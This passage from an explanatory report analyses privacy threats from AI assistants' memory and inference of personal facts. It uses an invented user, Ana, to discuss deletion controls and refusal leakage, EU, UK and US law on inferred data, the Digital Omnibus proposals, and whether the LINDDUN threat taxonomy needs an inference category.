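Unintervenability means that people cannot see, correct or erase what a system holds about them. Memory makes this problem more pressing because assistants save most memories without an explicit request. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, only 4% of 2,050 ChatGPT memories followed a message with such a request, for example "remember" or "note that". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 4.6% of 7,051 memory updates. Many users may be glad not to have to ask, but they then have to check what the assistant saved.

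Some of what ChatGPT saves to memory is inferred. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." When GPT-4o compared the 2,050 memories with what users had written, it rated 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some memories may have been rated too low because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive facts such as health information unless the user asked, yet 35% of the participants had health information in memory.

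Those memories were separate items that a user could read one by one. The newer system, introduced in 2026, builds a broader picture from many conversations, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes what users can review as a summary of the highlights. The table compares ChatGPT's main controls, based on OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

| Control | What it does | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
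| Memory summary | Shows a general picture that users can correct | Details that the summary omits |
| Sources | Lists chats, files or emails that contributed to a reply | Other factors that shaped the reply |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to a fact | The chat, file or email the fact came from |
| Deleting a saved memory | Stops its use in future replies | Mentions in past chats |
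| Deleting a chat | Removes the conversation | A memory saved from it |
| Turning memory off | Stops personalization from memory | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it back on |

Each of these controls works only on recorded text. If Ana's assistant concludes, while answering a request, that she is probably pregnant but doesn't write this down, she has nothing to inspect or delete. A list of sources beneath a hotel suggestion might show the nausea chat and the clinic email. That would be a useful warning, but Ana would still have to work out what the assistant had concluded from them.

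She could ask the assistant what it would guess about her health, but the answer would be a new inference, which might differ from whatever influenced the message to her manager. Asking would also add the guess to her chat history, where it might not have been before.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, reports that managing facts the model had inferred was perhaps the most complex problem for users. Participants wanted to view, edit and delete individual memories, and one asked for deletion on a timer. Those controls would help with a stored guess like the one about Nirvana, but not with a guess the model makes anew each time.

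### Deleting the clues and deleting the conclusion

Even a stored conclusion is hard to erase. In Ana's invented figures, the clues together are 36 times as likely if she is pregnant as if she is not. Suppose the nausea question accounts for a factor of 4, and the clinic visit and the juice for a factor of 3 each. If the clues are independent and the assistant has kept no notes, deleting them one at a time would change its estimate as follows.

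| What Ana has deleted | Remaining factor | Estimate that she is pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 80% |
| The nausea question | 9 | 50% |
| The nausea question and the clinic visit | 3 | 25% |
| All three | 1 | 10% |

If Ana deletes the most revealing message, the estimate is still five times the base rate. If the assistant has already saved a note such as "may be pregnant", the note would remain even if she deleted all three clues. If she deletes only the note, the software could write it again the next time it summarizes her chats.

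Software could deal with part of this by recording which messages each stored conclusion relies on. If Ana deleted one of those messages, the software would discard the conclusion or work it out again from the remaining ones. It could also label each memory as stated or inferred, so that she knew which ones to check.

A conclusion that Ana has rejected is harder to handle, because the assistant has to remember the rejection to avoid drawing the same conclusion again. A note such as "do not assume the user is pregnant" would make anyone who read it wonder whether she is. A broader instruction not to infer anything about her health would reveal less and would also cover conclusions she hadn't thought of. However, it would sometimes make the assistant less helpful.

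*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews with disabled people about three designs for an assistant's memory: a choice on each message of whether the assistant should remember it, personas with separate memories, and memories that expire. Eight participants discussed the choice on each message. Five wanted to see what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer comes from. One thought more control would help only if they could first trust AI not to be ableist.

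Of the three designs, the choice on each message seems to protect least against inference. Ana would have to recognize that a question about nausea was worth hiding, and Wang and colleagues' participants were poor at that kind of prediction. Separate memories and expiry dates can keep clues apart whether or not she recognizes them, but they also make the assistant forget some useful things.

### Denying an inference

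Non-repudiation threatens plausible deniability, the ability to deny something when nobody can prove otherwise. Logs are a common cause. Liao and colleagues analyzed a human resources chatbot whose logs kept voice inputs, transcripts and session identifiers, which could stop an employee from credibly denying that they made a sensitive request. Deleting a conversation doesn't always restore deniability. *Position* reports that a US court order in 2025 required OpenAI to preserve even chats users had deleted.

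Ana's log could prove that she asked about nausea, but not that she is pregnant. The 2011 definition of a non-repudiation threat required proof, so an 80% estimate that she is pregnant doesn't meet it on its own. But to rebut the estimate, she would have to reveal other private information, such as a stomach complaint that explains her question.

Survey researchers can give people better deniability with a method called randomized response. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers a sensitive question truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second toss decides between "yes" and "no". A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no (75% against 25%). If 10% of people have the trait, a "yes" raises the estimated chance that the person has it to only 25%, and anyone who gave that answer can say the coin decided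 it without revealing anything else, whereas Ana can't explain her clues that way.

How much an inference counts as evidence also depends on who uses it. A court might want much more than an 80% estimate, but a manager choosing someone for a long project could act on less and never mention it. Ana can't rebut a guess she doesn't know about. If she learned of a guess that she was pregnant, a test could settle it, but she would have no similar way to settle a guess that she was thinking of resigning.

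A false inference becomes harder to deny when software stores it as a plain statement. A note such as "User likes Nirvana" omits the request it was inferred from and how uncertain the inference was. If an assistant stored "User is pregnant" about a woman whose nausea came from medication, someone reading the note could easily mistakenly think she had said she was pregnant.

Her best evidence would be the original conversation, which would show that she had only asked about nausea. She would lose it if she deleted the conversation and the note survived. A log can protect a person as well as expose them. Liao and colleagues describe a similar danger with their chatbot, which could tell an employee that a holiday was approved and later deny having said so. It seems safest to delete the evidence and the conclusion at the same time.

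### When a refusal gives the answer away

Liao and colleagues mention that someone could detect a user's activities from an agent's logs or from which files it opens. A refusal to answer can also reveal that there is something to find. A missing reason can do the same when Ana's assistant usually gives one.

Suppose the manager's agent asks Ana's assistant whether a health matter affects her travel. If the assistant says "no" whenever there is nothing to report and "I can't discuss that" otherwise, the agent can infer from a refusal that one does.

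Let p be the share of people who have something to hide. Let r be how often the assistant refuses for them, and q how often it refuses for everyone else. Then

chance that a refusal hides something = pr / (pr + (1 − p)q)

The table uses invented figures in which 10% of people have something to hide and the assistant always refuses for them.

| How often it refuses when there is nothing to hide | Chance that a refusal hides something |
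|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 20% of the time | 36% |
| Always | 10% |

In the last row, the refusal reveals nothing, because the manager's estimate doesn't change. Consistent answers help because the reply no longer depends on the secret. The software should decide how to respond based on the question and who is asking, before it consults Ana's records. It should also use fixed wording, since a model that writes each refusal anew might sound more guarded when it has seen information it should withhold.

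The consistency has to hold over time and across users. If the assistant answered "no" in March and refused in June, the manager could learn as much from the change as from an answer. If most of Ana's colleagues are well and let their assistants say so, the few refusals will stand out, so refusing by default for all users protects her better than a setting she turns on herself.

The assistant can avoid hinting at the reasons for a change by giving every question about them the same reply, such as "I only handle dates, so please ask Ana". It then can't give a harmless "no", even when Ana would like it to. Always saying "no" would also avoid the hint, but the assistant would sometimes be lying to her manager in her name.

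## Non-compliance: how the law treats inferred facts and agents that choose their own steps

Six of LINDDUN's seven threat types apply regardless of local rules. If software links Ana's nausea question to her clinic visit, the two are linked whether she lives in Dallas or Dublin. The seventh, non-compliance, depends on rules such as data protection laws, technical standards and the company's own privacy policy. It covers a guess about Ana's health only to the extent that those rules do, and they differ from place to place.

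### From broken promises to broken laws

The 2011 definition of non-compliance covered only a system's own privacy policy and its users' consent, so a company could reduce the threat by promising less. If its policy allowed it to infer anything from users' mail, and Ana had clicked to accept, an assistant that guessed she was pregnant would comply under that definition.

The current wording adds legislation, standards and good practice, so following a permissive policy is no longer enough to comply. *Risk management method for data protection and privacy V2* (Crepax, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) adapted LINDDUN to the GDPR and divided non-compliance into four narrower threats. The table applies them to Ana's assistant.

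| Refinement | What it could mean for Ana's assistant |
|---|---|
| Unlawful ground | The company has no legal basis for using her clinic visit to guess at her health |
| Undefined purpose | The company says only that it reads her mail "to help" |
| Undetected data subject categories | Her mailbox also contains facts about other people, perhaps including children |
| Undetected personal data categories | The company thinks it holds calendar entries but also holds a guess about a pregnancy |

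The last refinement fits inference best.

Crepax and colleagues also point out that the GDPR requires organizations to assess high-risk processing before starting it, and sets a higher standard for sensitive data and children's data. How the law classifies an inferred fact therefore affects how much protection the company has to build.

### Whether a guess is personal data

The GDPR applies to "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The EU Court of Justice read this phrase broadly in *Nowak* (2017), where an Irish accountancy candidate had asked to see his exam script. The court held that the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments count as information and can relate to someone through their content, purpose or effect. An assistant's estimate that Ana is pregnant easily meets this definition.

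An earlier case, *YS and Others* (2014), is harder to reconcile with this. Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The court held that the facts about them were personal data but the analysis was not, since it concerned how the law applied to those facts. A company would seem to have a weak argument if it compared its model's reasoning about Ana to that analysis, because a conclusion about her body is not an interpretation of the law.

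*Nowak* also limits people's ability to correct a guess about them. The court observed that exam candidates can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers, since the answers accurately record what they knew on the day. By the same logic, a company could argue that "probably pregnant, 80%" is an accurate record of an estimate even if Ana isn't pregnant. The argument would be much weaker if its software had stored "User is pregnant".

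Under California's privacy statute, personal information explicitly includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer. In a March 2022 opinion, the state's Attorney General concluded that people who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see inferences it generated internally, unless the business can show that an exception applies.

He sets two conditions: the business must have drawn the inference from a kind of information the statute lists, and must have used it to create a profile. It doesn't matter whether the underlying facts came from the consumer, a data broker or public records. The second condition excludes some trivial deductions, such as when a shop works out a customer's nine-digit postal code to deliver a parcel, because the shop isn't trying to predict what the customer is like. He also says that a business has to reveal its conclusions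 about a person but not the algorithm behind them, which may be a trade secret.

A memory note that Ana may be pregnant would probably meet both conditions, but a guess that the assistant makes while ordering dinner and then discards might not. Even if it did, the company would have nothing to show her. The GDPR covers the assistant's use of her mail even if the assistant never records a conclusion, because "processing" includes consulting, combining and using data.

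California's right to delete is narrower than its right to know. It covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and a business could argue that it didn't collect its own inferences from anyone. So Ana might be entitled to read the note but not to have it erased. The GDPR has a similar but less important gap. Its right to take data to another service covers only data that people provided, though its rights of access and erasure have no such limit.

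### Whether a guess is sensitive data

The GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. Until a Lithuanian case, C-184/20, in August 2022, it was unclear whether these categories included facts that could only be deduced.

Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organizations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. Each declaration included the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers could often deduce the person's sexual orientation from the two names, although nobody had to declare it.

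The court concluded that data are sensitive if they can reveal a fact such as a person's ethnic origin or health through comparison or deduction. The wording of the GDPR gave some support to a narrower reading. It refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin, opinions or beliefs, but to data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, which might suggest a more direct link. The court rejected this distinction because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and because leaving out indirect disclosures would undermine the rule's purpose of giving people a high level of protection where the intrusion could be especially serious.

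Two later rulings are more relevant to software that infers personal facts. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned tracking on other companies' websites, the court held that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though a customer might be buying for somebody else, because a certain degree of probability that the medicines are for the customer is enough.

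Together, these rulings cover Ana's case well. Her clues point to a health condition, and the law protects her even if the assistant wasn't looking for one. It would also protect the 18 women in the invented table whom the assistant would wrongly flag.

They don't set a minimum probability, however. Before the assistant reads anything, its estimate for every woman in the example is 10%, and it would be odd to call that health data about each of them. An 80% estimate very likely is health data. With the lower base rate used earlier, the same clues gave 27%, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts. Ordinary data could also become sensitive merely because a stronger model can infer more from it. CIPL's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), a report from a policy institute, argues that reading the categories too broadly diverts limited compliance resources from the risks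 that matter most to people. That concern is more reasonable for dinner orders than for a clinic appointment.

Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, gives more weight to intention than the EU does. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organizations to consider whether they intend to infer something sensitive or to treat someone differently because of it. An assistant that could infer a pregnancy, but isn't intended to, might therefore fall under the rule on sensitive data in Ireland but not in Britain.

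Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 addresses inference more explicitly than either. It covers health information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning, and defines "collecting" to include inferring, so an analyst there can classify the guess about Ana without relying on a series of court rulings. California also protects health information as sensitive, but people have no right to limit its use if the business handles it without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them.

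A company in the EU can often justify using ordinary data because it needs the data to perform a contract with the user, but that isn't among the exceptions for health data. Under this classification, the company would probably need Ana's explicit consent, which has to be specific and informed. As Wang and colleagues' participants showed, people are poor at anticipating what a model can infer from a text, so she would probably learn little from a general consent box.

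### When a cheap model can name the author

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if someone is "reasonably likely" to use the available means to identify them. Anyone judging this should consider the cost and time identification would take, the available technology and how it is developing.

The leading case on this test is *Breyer* (2016). German federal websites stored visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The websites' operators couldn't match the addresses to names, but visitors' internet providers could. The court held that the addresses could be personal data for the operators, because they had legal channels for getting the names after a cyberattack. It added that a means of identifying someone is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, money and labor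 that the risk of identification is insignificant.

Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, explains the case with two properties. Distinguishability means the data can set one person apart from others. Availability means someone relevant can get the further information needed to identify that person. A forum post about a relapse may contain enough detail to be distinguishing. Language models mainly change availability, because an agent can search for the further information.

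Lermen and colleagues' agent identified many Hacker News users for $1 to $4 per attempt, so the objection about disproportionate effort is much weaker than it was in 2016. At those prices, trying to name everyone on a forum with 10,000 members would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which few people would spend out of curiosity. But someone with a grudge against a former colleague could try to identify that one person for $1 to $4, so a post could be safe from a bulk attack and still be exposed to a targeted one.

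It is unclear whether a court would consider the person with the grudge. Stalla-Bourdillon finds that the court has focused on the expected use of the data, such as prosecuting hackers in *Breyer*, and hasn't expressly stressed the need to consider unintended attackers. The expected use was again decisive in *Scania* (2023), which concerned vehicle identification numbers that a manufacturer shares with independent repairers. The court held that if the repairers can reasonably link a number to an owner, the number is personal data for them and, indirectly, for the manufacturer.

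*EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, is the case closest to the problem of anonymous text. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited shareholders and creditors to comment. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

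The court agreed with the supervisor that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone. If Deloitte couldn't identify the writers, the comments might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands. But the agency could identify them, and its duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

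Lawyers have summarized the ruling in different ways. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, a law firm article, takes it to mean that data are personal only where the controller has actual means of identification. This omits the court's condition that Deloitte be unable to identify people by other means, including by cross-checking the comments against other information. Withholding the key meets that condition for a column of numbers, but it might not be enough for a paragraph about someone's job, town and losses if the recipient has a search agent.

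An analyst should therefore assess the text together with its likely recipient. Codes may still be enough for comments of a few words. It would be risky to treat transcripts of long interviews with scientists as legally anonymous, since Lermen and colleagues' agent appeared to identify some of those scientists. The analyst would also have to repeat the assessment as models improve.

### Purpose limitation when nobody has fixed the steps

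Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, organizations must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Companies usually meet this requirement by writing down the purposes beside the processing steps. This is difficult with an agent, because it chooses its steps after the user makes a request.

The law requires a company to specify its purposes, though, not every operation. If Ana asks her assistant to postpone a trip, it may open her calendar, check her mail for the manager's address and draft a message, all for the same purpose. Her request doesn't justify saving a note about her health for later. If the assistant suggests an aisle seat because it has guessed that she is pregnant, the purpose is still travel, but the company needs a legal exception to process health data. Under the GDPR's rule on data minimization,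 the guess must also be necessary for that purpose.

Under the GDPR, whether a new use of data is compatible with the original one depends on factors including the link between the two purposes, the setting in which the organization collected the data, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. Using Ana's calendar to choose a date for the trip is clearly compatible, while using it to advertise prams fails on almost every factor. Mentioning the clinic to her manager is harder to judge, because it serves the trip but could affect her career.

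In a January 2026 report on agents, the ICO warned that companies may define purposes too broadly so that general-purpose agents can attempt open-ended tasks. It also warned that agents may use more personal information than a task needs or infer sensitive facts by accident. The report gives the regulator's early thinking and does not prescribe a method for preventing this. One workable method would be to attach a purpose to each request and each data source, and have the software block combinations the company hasn't justified. The agent might then be able to use Ana's health questions to find a doctor but not to write to her manager.

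Responsibility is also uncertain. In European law, the controller is the person or organization that decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An agent isn't a person or an organization, so it can't be either one, and a company can't hold it responsible instead. The ICO report says that organizations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy, but acknowledges that a long supply chain makes it hard to assign the roles. Spain's data protection agency also directed its February 2026 guidance on agents at the organizations that use them.

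Under guidelines the EDPB finalized in 2021, a processor may choose technical details, such as which software to use, but only the controller may decide the "essential means", which include what kinds of data to use, whose data to use, and who receives it. An agent makes these choices when it selects which mailbox folder to read or decides what to tell a hotel. It seems best to treat an organization that lets an agent make those choices as having made them itself.

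The roles then depend on who supplied the assistant:

- **Ana subscribes to it privately.** The company that offers it decides how memory works and what else to do with her data, so it is probably a controller. Ana's own use may fall under the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities, but the exemption doesn't protect the company, and a message about a work trip may not be purely personal.
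- **Her employer supplies it.** The employer is probably the controller and the vendor a processor. If the vendor starts using her conversations for its own ends, such as training its models, it becomes a controller for that use.

A shop or hotel that receives information from the assistant would normally be a controller of its own copy. In the second case, the employer may also be legally responsible for a guess about Ana's pregnancy that no human in the company wanted or has seen.

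### Rules aimed at inference itself

Most of these rules regulate inference because it involves personal data, but the EU's AI Act prohibits certain inferences directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with exceptions for some law enforcement uses.

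These bans cover little of what a language model can infer. The European Commission's guidelines limit the emotion ban to inferences from biometric data, so it would apply to a system that infers from an employee's voice that she is stressed, but not to one that infers this from her emails. The human resources chatbot that Liao and colleagues analyzed kept both voice inputs and transcripts, so its operator could face different rules for a recording of a sentence and its transcript. Neither ban would stop Ana's assistant from guessing that she is pregnant, because the clues are text and calendar entries, and the biometric ban doesn't list health.

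The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions can also apply to an inference. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank refused the loan. The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, rejecting the agency's argument that only the bank had made a decision. If an employer's software scored workers on how likely they were to take long leave, and managers relied on the scores when promoting people, the same reasoning could apply to whoever produced the scores. It wouldn't apply to a hint in a message that a manager reads and weighs independently.

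### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR and several other laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft contained the changes most relevant to Ana. It would have limited the strictest protection to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive fact. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, characteristics inferred by profiling or cross-referencing would no longer have qualified automatically.

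The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, illustrated the effect with the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones. The company notices that an employee visits a health clinic at lunchtime, infers a health condition and keeps the inference on record for promotion decisions. The leaked text would have removed special protection from that inference, and presumably from the one about Ana. It would also have reversed the result of the Lithuanian case.

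The Commission dropped its planned change to the scope of sensitive data before publishing its proposal to amend the GDPR. *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) reports that the chair of the European Data Protection Board was "quite relieved". The table compares the versions.

| Version | Personal data | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR as it stands | Information about an identifiable person | Includes facts that someone can deduce |
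| Leaked draft, November 2025 | Depends on whether the particular holder can identify the person | Only what the data directly reveal |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Depends on whether the particular holder can identify the person | Still includes deduced facts, with a new exception for developing and operating AI |
| Council's position, October 2026 | Definition unchanged, with new wording on coded data and identifiability | Exception for AI kept, with added safeguards |

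The Commission's published proposal still included a disputed addition on identifiability. Under it, information would not be personal for an organization that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. An IAPP analysis maintained that the addition merely reflected existing case law. EDPB and EDPS (2026) disagreed and urged lawmakers to reject it because it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

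Each side has a point about a different part of the proposal. The idea that data can be personal for one organization and not for another follows from *EDPS v SRB*. But the Commission also proposed that information should not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. That is hard to reconcile with *Scania*, in which the recipients' ability to identify owners made the data indirectly personal for the manufacturer too. For a company that publishes anonymous forum posts and can't name the writers itself, the difference could determine whether it has to consider that readers might identify them with search agents.

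Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council, sided with the regulators. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they had opposed the new definition since February 2026 and kept the existing one in the position they agreed in October. According to the Council of the EU, a new Article 29a would instead move part of the "reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding text. The Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also added a paragraph on passing coded data to someone who can identify the people in it.

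The exception for AI is the remaining part of the proposal that could affect Ana. In the Commission's version, developers would have to try to keep sensitive data out of their systems and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the system from using the data in its outputs or disclosing it to others. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council kept the exception, which covers operating AI systems as well as developing them, and added safeguards. The exception seems designed for health facts that happen to be in a training set. It is much less clear whether it would excuse an assistant that infers a new health fact from a user's mailbox, and a message that hints at pregnancy would look like the kind of output the safeguards are meant to prevent.

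None of this was law in early December 2026. The Council can't begin negotiations with the European Parliament until the Parliament agrees its own position, which was due in February according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). That date now looks doubtful, because *Digital Omnibus*, a December article from Sweden's business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament has paused its talks over a split in its largest group, the center-right EPP. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading the work, also opposes changing the definition of personal data. The Council gave final approval in June to a separate part of the package, which amends the AI Act, according to *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness,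 2026).

### Where an analyst would find the threat to Ana

Non-compliance could appear in three places on the diagram of Ana's assistant. At the process, the company may lack a valid exception for inferring her health. At the memory store, it may be keeping a category of data that its records don't mention. On the arrow to her manager, it may be using her calendar for something incompatible with the reason she shared it. An analyst who knows the local law can record each of these as a threat even if the inference is wrong or the company never wanted it.

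How serious each one is depends on where Ana lives. The table assumes that a company large enough for these laws to apply has saved a note that she may be pregnant.

| Place | Is the note personal data? | Does it get extra protection as health data? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Very likely, whether or not it is right or intended |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Likely if the company meant to infer it or acts on it |
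| California | Yes, if the company uses it to create a profile | Yes, but her right to limit its use depends on the company's purpose |
| Washington State | Yes | Yes, because the statute covers inferred health data |
| A place without a privacy law | Only if the company's own policy treats it as such | Only if the policy provides for it |

In the last row, the analyst again relies on the 2011 definition and can compare the software only with what the company promised. In that case, the note could still keep Ana from being promoted, but an analyst who checked only for non-compliance would have no rule to list the note under.

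## Whether inference needs a category of its own

A company that wants to find the guess about Ana's pregnancy wherever its users live can't rely on LINDDUN's non-compliance type. Privacy threat researchers disagree about whether one of the other six types already covers the guess or inference needs its own type.

### What would justify a new category

A taxonomy is a tool for finding threats, so a new kind of harm isn't by itself a reason to add a category. Four findings would each count in favor of one:

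- Analysts who use the existing list overlook the threat.
- The threat arises at a place in the system that the existing types don't lead analysts to examine.
- It needs different countermeasures from the threats that analysts currently group it with.
- Analysts can't agree which existing type it belongs to.

Overlooking a threat is the most serious problem, because nobody defends against a threat that isn't on the list. Disagreeing about which category it belongs in is less serious. If one analyst classifies the guess about Ana as linking and another as disclosure, both have found it, although their reports will be harder to compare.

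Any of these findings might also support a smaller change than an eighth type. KU Leuven could add a threat characteristic to an existing tree, or analysts could ask an extra question.

### Four positions

People who would keep the seven types can argue that linking, as currently worded, already covers learning more about a person, and that experienced analysts do use the profiling node in its tree. They can add that every change to the list has drawbacks, so it would be better to keep the types as they are and add examples. This argument assumes that other analysts would use the node as experienced ones do, which is doubtful.

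People who want to refine the list can accept that linking covers the guess Ana's assistant makes and still expect analysts to miss it. Wuyts's participants didn't discover threats missing from the catalogue. "Profiling" also suggests a deliberate attempt to build a picture of someone, whereas the assistant may guess at a pregnancy while ordering dinner. Defenses depend on how a threat arises, which LINDDUN records in the lower nodes of its trees, so the trees need a new node, perhaps called "deriving an unrecorded fact", though it will help only if analysts read that far down.

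The case for an eighth type is that producing a fact differs from moving one. Linking relates items, identifying attaches them to a person, and disclosure passes them on, so each seems to need an item that the system already holds. A derived fact may not be in any store or flow, so an analyst could check everything on the diagram against all seven types without recording an inference such as "pregnant". With an eighth type, the analyst would have to look for derived facts at every element.

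The claim that the existing types need a recorded item fits the 2011 definitions better than the current ones. An eighth type would also need a limit, or it would flag almost every process that contains a language model. Applying general knowledge to a person is often harmless, as the argument about the smoker showed.

The fourth position would replace categories of data with norms for how information flows, as in contextual integrity. Labels such as "sensitive" and "harmless" are unreliable because a model can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. An agent also chooses what to tell whom while it works. On this view, analysts should write down which flows are acceptable and test whether the agent keeps to them.

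In *Beyond Data Privacy*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trace the newer risks to the autonomy of language models instead of to sensitive training data, and doubt that existing data privacy frameworks will always suit those risks. *Position* describes contextual integrity as valuable but still difficult to put into practice. Contextual integrity also evaluates flows of information, and a guess that stays inside the assistant isn't a flow to anyone. Analysts who use it would still need some kind of list to help them notice which flows to examine.

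### What KU Leuven added and left out

The most thorough test of the existing types is the extension of LINDDUN to generative AI. Liao and colleagues built on LINDDUN because frameworks written from scratch take a long time to develop and are often too abstract to reuse or too specific to apply to other systems. They also wanted analysts to be able to compare new results with old ones.

The study began with a literature review, which covered 65 papers according to the description of the method and 58 according to the introduction. The team mapped the attacks in these papers to LINDDUN's threat types. Three threat modeling researchers then applied the ordinary method to a human resources chatbot and listed 127 threats, which two industry practitioners reviewed. When a threat didn't seem to fit, experts met to decide whether LINDDUN needed a new characteristic. Finally, the team applied the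 extended list to the assistant that books travel and composes messages, which produced 98 threats and no further characteristics.

All seven types survived. The nine new characteristics belong to three of them.

| Threat type | New characteristic | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | Data type structure | Someone can recover personal data from a model's intermediate calculations |
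| Data disclosure | Fabrication | The system invents personal data that people may treat as accurate |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Access to training data | People can't see what a model learned about them |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Access to hallucinated data | People can't see what a model might invent about them |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Correcting or erasing training data | Developers generally can't remove selected facts from a trained model |
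| Unawareness and unintervenability | Correcting or erasing hallucinated data | No record exists to correct or erase |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Interference with personal decision making | The system manipulates someone's choices |
| Non-compliance | EU AI Act | The system breaks that law |
| Non-compliance | AI standards and best practices | The system departs from them |

None of the nine mentions attribute inference. The data type structure characteristic has a branch called "data derivations", but this refers to numbers inside a model from which an attacker could recover the original data, not to conclusions about a person.

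Fabrication arguably covers a false guess that the assistant presents as fact. If so, LINDDUN now has a specific entry for the 18 cases in which the assistant would wrongly flag a woman as pregnant, but none for the 72 in which it would be right.

There is good reason to think the team deliberately left out a separate category for inference. It added other entries, including a new branch for manipulation, and its account of common attacks already covers inference, both by systems that derive personal attributes from users' prompts and by attackers who infer them from a model's replies.

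The finding that only 9 of the 98 agent threats needed a new characteristic is weaker support for the existing types than it looks, because the count includes only threats that the analysts noticed. They started from LINDDUN's trees, so they were more likely to notice threats that the trees describe and may have missed others for want of a category. The literature review also excluded studies in which generative AI is mainly the attacker, and much of the research on attribute inference presents it that way. At least one such study, by Staab and colleagues, was still included.

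The agent analysis also left out interactions that the team had already examined in the chatbot, so 9% isn't the share for a complete assistant. The extension can't show how many threats the analysts missed, either. A more informative test would be to give a second team the same diagram and a list that names derivation, such as PANOPTIC, and compare the results.

### Five types of incident and 1,322 papers

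Mireshghallah and Li treat inference separately. In *Position*, they sort incidents involving language models into five types, according to whose data is exposed, who sees it and what role the model plays. They then used GPT-4.1 to find 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and to assign each one to a type.

| Incident type | Role of the model | Share of papers | Example involving Ana |
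|---|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage | Data store | 48.4% | A model trained on her chats repeats one |
| Direct chat leakage | Not directly involved | 43.6% | A thief steals the company's chat logs |
| Context leakage | Autonomous agent | 2.0% | The assistant tells her manager about the clinic |
| Attribute inference | Inference engine | 5.8% | A stranger has a model guess her age from public posts |
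| Attribute aggregation | Search engine | 0.2% | A stranger has an agent find her pet's name |

The 5.8% is about 77 papers, many of them on older methods for inferring attributes from numerical representations of text, and the 0.2% is about three papers. GPT-4.1's labels matched human labels for 96% of 50 test papers, and a 4% error rate across the whole collection would affect about 53 papers. The exact size of the smallest group is therefore uncertain, but such errors wouldn't change the conclusion that researchers have mostly studied other topics. The count also leaves out attribute inference attacks on training data, which Mireshghallah and Li put in the first row.

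The neglect varies by field. The last three types in the table account for 20% of the papers at language processing conferences, 13.4% at security conferences and only 4.4% at machine learning conferences. Mireshghallah and Li attribute the imbalance to the large communities around techniques such as differential privacy and encrypted computation. That explanation has little to do with threat taxonomies, so the count is weak evidence that LINDDUN causes analysts to overlook inference. Still, an analyst who looks for published examples will find few.

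The five types also show how a category for inference can miss a case like Ana's. *Position* describes attribute inference as something a malicious user does to a bystander. Ana is the user, and nobody needs to be malicious. The context leakage row covers the message to her manager, but no row clearly covers a guess that her own assistant makes and doesn't disclose. A new type in LINDDUN would need a definition that doesn't depend on a particular attacker.

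### Where the threat arises

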